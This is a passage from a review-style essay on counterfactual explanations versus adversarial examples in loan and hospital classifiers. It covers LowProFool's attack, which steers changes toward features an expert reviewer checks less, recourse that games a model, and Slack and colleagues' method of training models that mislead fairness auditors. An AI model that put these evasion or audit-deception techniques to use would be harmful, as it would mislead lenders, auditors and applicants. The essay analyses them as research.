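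Taken literally, the condition excludes many of the methods in use. The search through a generator found a larger change for the same applicant, (0.375, 0.75). ACE and MiCE also accept larger changes to produce a realistic face or a fluent sentence. Verma and colleagues describe a short path across the decision boundary that leaves the data manifold and a longer one that stays on it, and count both end points as valid counterfactuals. Even Wachter and colleagues, who made closeness part of their ideal, write that the smallest change may not be the most helpful.

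Freiesleben replies that anyone who prefers a more distant input is admitting that the distance measure does not suit the purpose. The measure could include plausibility, so that the realistic input becomes the nearest. But if people can adjust the measure freely, they can make almost any altered input the nearest, and requiring the nearest input then rules out almost nothing.

A weaker requirement, that no part of the change be superfluous, would rule out the gender example. The generator's answer meets this requirement. If the applicant undoes either the extra income or the extra savings, her score falls to −0.75 and the bank refuses her again. The application with the changed gender fails, because the bank would still approve it with the original gender.

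### When nobody knows the true label

The misclassification condition only makes sense if the altered input has a true label. People can usually label a photograph by looking at it. Freiesleben grants that some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree or the input is unrealistic, and he accepts that such inputs cannot be adversarial.

Browne and Swift argue that when a bank or a court uses a model to make decisions, there is no truth independent of the decision. If "approve" only means that the bank approves, the model can never be wrong, so nobody can fool it. This argument goes too far for credit data that record whether borrowers repaid. Even then, the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and the altered applicant in a counterfactual does not exist.

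In other datasets, the label is itself a decision. A model that predicts whether a court will grant bail counts as wrong when its prediction differs from the court's decision, even if that decision was mistaken. Freiesleben's loan example is unclear about whether its labels are decisions or outcomes. The bank trains its model on records of its past lending policy, but the example then treats repayment as the truth.

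Some authors use a substitute for the true label. According to Verma and colleagues, Laugel and colleagues propose calling a counterfactual justified if a continuous chain of points connects it to the training data. *Counterfactual Training* explicitly departs from Freiesleben by separating explanations from attacks according to the size of the change, and it cites the original description of attacks as imperceptible in support.

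The size criterion works well for photographs, since people who cannot see a change will not change their label, but it works less well in other cases. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) mentions a clearly visible patch that makes a classifier always predict the same class, and rotated copies of an image that look alike but are far apart by the usual distance measures. In a table, a small change can alter the true label, which may be what happened in Senthilkumar's tests on house prices. The criterion also does not require the prediction to change. This is harmless in training, where the aim is to keep predictions steady near real data, but an input that the model still classifies correctly is not a successful attack.

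### Two extra pets

In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank's model has learned that applicants with more pets repay more often. This may be because pets are expensive, so their owners tend to have more money, or because people with pets more often have children and are more reliable. Owning pets does not itself cause repayment. An applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. She probably will not have to prove it, since fish and birds often have no official documents.

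Suppose the bank's formula becomes 2 × income + savings + 0.75 × pets − 4. The applicant has no pets and still scores −1.5. She can bring her score up to zero in several ways:

| What she does | What changes in the world | Her chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| claims two pets | nothing | the same |
| buys two pets | she owns two pets | the same or slightly lower, since pets cost money |
| earns £7,500 more | her income | higher |

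The model receives the same input whether a person falsely claims to own pets or actually buys them, so no search over inputs can distinguish a lie from a truthful change.

"With two pets, you would have been approved" is still a correct counterfactual explanation of this model. It may be the most useful one for the bank's developers, because it shows that the model relies on pets. Following it as advice would get the applicant the loan without making them more likely to repay it. Browne and Swift's criterion correctly classifies the sentence as an explanation, since everyone knows what a pet is, but the same change can still be an attack even though the feature is meaningful.

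### An attack that avoids what the expert checks

Freiesleben took the pets from Ballet and colleagues, who developed an attack on credit models called LowProFool. They assume that an employee who reviews loan applications will check important features such as income most carefully. The attacker should therefore rely on the others. LowProFool searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖

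Here L is the model's loss for the target class t, and v ⊙ δ multiplies each feature's change by that feature's importance. The attack follows the gradient, keeps every feature within the range found in the data, and returns the input with the smallest weighted change among those that flipped the prediction.

Suppose the importances are 1 for income, 0.5 for savings and 0.1 for pets. The smallest weighted change that gains the applicant 1.5 points is then about £470 more income, £930 more savings and 1.75 pets. Without the weights, the smallest change would be about £5,400 more income, £2,700 more savings and 0.2 pets. LowProFool treats whole numbers as continuous, so the attacker would have to round the pets to two.

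Wachter's method and LowProFool use the same formula with different weights. Wachter's method divides each change by the feature's typical spread, while LowProFool multiplies it by the feature's importance to an expert. Wachter and colleagues are right that much of the difference between attacks and explanations on tabular data comes from the distance measure.

Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with 250 applicants from each. The sizes are relative to DeepFool's, so a value below 1 means a smaller change:

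| Dataset | Flip rate | ℓ2 size | Size weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Credit card default | 86% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

LowProFool made larger changes overall but smaller changes to the features that counted as important. However, no expert took part. Each feature's importance was its correlation with the outcome, and the test reported the same weighted size of change that the attack minimises. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was about four times the distance from an applicant to the nearest other applicant, which is hard to call imperceptible. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later compared five attacks by several measures. Among the three with no fixed budget, LowProFool was less imperceptible than DeepFool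 and the C&W attack, and it tended to make larger changes to features that vary little between people.

The tests also count every changed prediction as a success, whether or not the altered applicant would repay, so nobody knows how many of the results are adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. Ballet and colleagues believe the attack succeeds because the model relies on features that experts consider unimportant. If so, a bank could use the attack as an explanation method to find out which of these features can change a decision.

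### Advice that changes the facts

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, base a method on the distinction between acceptance, a change in the prediction, and improvement, a change in the actual condition being predicted. Actions that bring acceptance without improvement are gaming. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops may get a visitor in without changing her risk of infection, whereas vaccination lowers that risk. Ordinary counterfactual explanations are based only on the prediction, so they may recommend the cough drops.

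ICR looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the fact is favourable (here, no infection), x is what the hospital knows about the visitor beforehand, and γ is the required confidence. The notation do(a) means that someone carries out the action. People without a cough are less often infected, but suppressing a cough does not cure anybody. Suppose the visitor has a 70% chance of being uninfected, which cough drops leave unchanged and a vaccination would raise to 90%. If γ is 85%, ICR recommends the vaccination.

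To estimate this probability, the method needs information about how the features and the outcome affect one another. With a full set of causal equations, it can estimate the effect for this visitor, taking her symptoms into account. With only a causal graph and no hidden common causes, it estimates the effect for people who match her on the features that the action cannot influence, such as postcode.

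An improvement does not help the visitor if the model still rejects them. König and colleagues nevertheless decided not to require acceptance as well as improvement, because that would withhold effective advice merely because of the model's limitations. When the full equations are known, they propose a new predictor for people who have acted on the advice, based on both their earlier and current features. When only the graph is known, they find that the original predictor is sufficient if it is optimal.

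They argue that a bank also has reason to prefer advice that leads to real improvement. If it promises loans to applicants who follow advice that games the model, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it promises nothing, an applicant may follow advice such as owning two pets and still be refused a loan after the next model update. A real improvement would count in the applicant's favour under any accurate model.

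On synthetic and partly synthetic data, ICR led to both improvement and acceptance, unlike existing methods. This result assumes correct causal knowledge, but Verma and colleagues note that complete causal graphs are rare in practice. A bank that guessed the graph wrongly could confidently give bad advice.

ICR is meant to provide recourse, not to explain the model. König and colleagues write that recourse has to reflect how the world works, while an explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect how the model reached it. An applicant who wants to complain that the bank counts pets therefore needs the counterfactual about pets. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

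### Counterfactuals that change with half a year of age

A model's owner can also exploit weaknesses in the search for explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that seem fair to an auditor who compares how far refused men and women would have to change to be approved. The owner knows a small perturbation δ that makes the search return much cheaper advice for men. In one loan example, it changes a man's age by half a year. The training has two parts:

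1. Train the model together with δ, so that the model is accurate, δ is small, and the model approves refused men once δ is added to their records.
2. Keep δ fixed and train the model further, so that the search finds equally costly changes for men and women from their real records but much cheaper ones for men after adding δ.

The trick relies on the search settling in different local minima depending on where it starts. The search follows the gradient from a man's real record to a distant solution, but it reaches a closer one when it starts from the shifted record.

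Slack and colleagues tested four explanation methods that improve a counterfactual step by step, including Wachter's, on loan and violent crime data. The perturbation made the recommended changes 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, and the researchers report no loss of accuracy.

This is good evidence that an explanation can inherit the instability of an attack-like search, but weaker evidence against counterfactuals as Freiesleben defines them. The model would approve the nearby solution whichever record the search started from, so it is also a valid counterfactual for the man's real record, and the original search missed it. An exact search would not miss it, because shifting a record by δ changes its distance to the nearest approved input by at most the length of δ. If δ has length 0.5 and the model approves the shifted record, the real record is at most 0.5 away from approval,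 even if the search returned a counterfactual 20 away.

Exact search has a milder instability. If two points on the boundary are almost equally near the applicant's record, one with more income and the other with more savings, a tiny change to the record can switch the advice from one to the other, even though the distance to the boundary hardly changes.

The experiments also concern models built to deceive, so they don't show how often ordinary models cause the same problem by accident. In a toy example with an ordinarily trained model, the searches from the real and the shifted record ended at the same minimum.

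### Making recourse more stable

Slack and colleagues found that the search became more robust when they added noise to its starting point, let fewer features change, or used a simpler model. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended running the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result, so an auditor who follows their full procedure may be harder to deceive.

Advice can also fail because the model changes. Freiesleben points out that an applicant may need years to raise her salary, and by then the bank may refuse her because of her age or use a different algorithm. König and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues that counterfactuals on the data manifold hold up better than standard ones after the model is retrained on the same data. This is a practical reason to accept a larger but more plausible change, contrary to Freiesleben's proximity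 condition.

Another approach is to train the model so that recourse exists. *Counterfactual Training* describes a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2024) that gives people a high probability of being able to reach the favourable decision by deliberately making the model susceptible to targeted adversarial examples for that decision, within limits on which features may change. An attacker could presumably use the same susceptibility. Whether the method provides meaningful recourse or just makes the model easier to fool depends on whether the permitted changes also improve the person's actual situation.

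### Disputes about words and disputes about results

Whether to call a misclassified counterfactual an adversarial example is a dispute about words. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) includes an incorrect prediction in its definition of an adversarial example but still names intent as the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, and no experiment could show that it should have chosen one criterion or the other. The dispute over the perfect classifier is also about words, because Wachter and colleagues can accept everything in the thought experiment and still call any result of the search "adversarial".

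Their claim about distances, by contrast, can be tested, because it implies that a better distance should turn attacks on photographs into explanations that people can see. Freiesleben doubts this, because the altered photograph looks almost identical to the original and any sensible distance would rate the two as close. Results from Elliott and colleagues support him. When they penalized changes inside the network, the perturbation moved onto the object but stayed invisible. The claim about possible worlds has more evidence behind it. When ACE used an image generator to restrict an attack, visible changes such as smiles appeared without any change to the classifier.

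Browne and Swift predict that counterfactuals for image networks will not explain anything until researchers can interpret the hidden layers. This now looks too strong, because the counterfactuals of Boreiko and colleagues led them to watermarks in the training photographs although nobody had assigned a meaning to any hidden unit. The individually meaningless pixels formed letters that a person could recognise.

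Freiesleben's emphasis on the true label has the most practical consequences. It implies that advice that changes only the model's prediction will stop working if many applicants follow it and the bank retrains the model on how they repaid. Advice that makes people more likely to repay should keep working after the retraining. The evidence for this so far comes from simulated data, but a lender could test it by recording which advice borrowers followed and whether they repaid.
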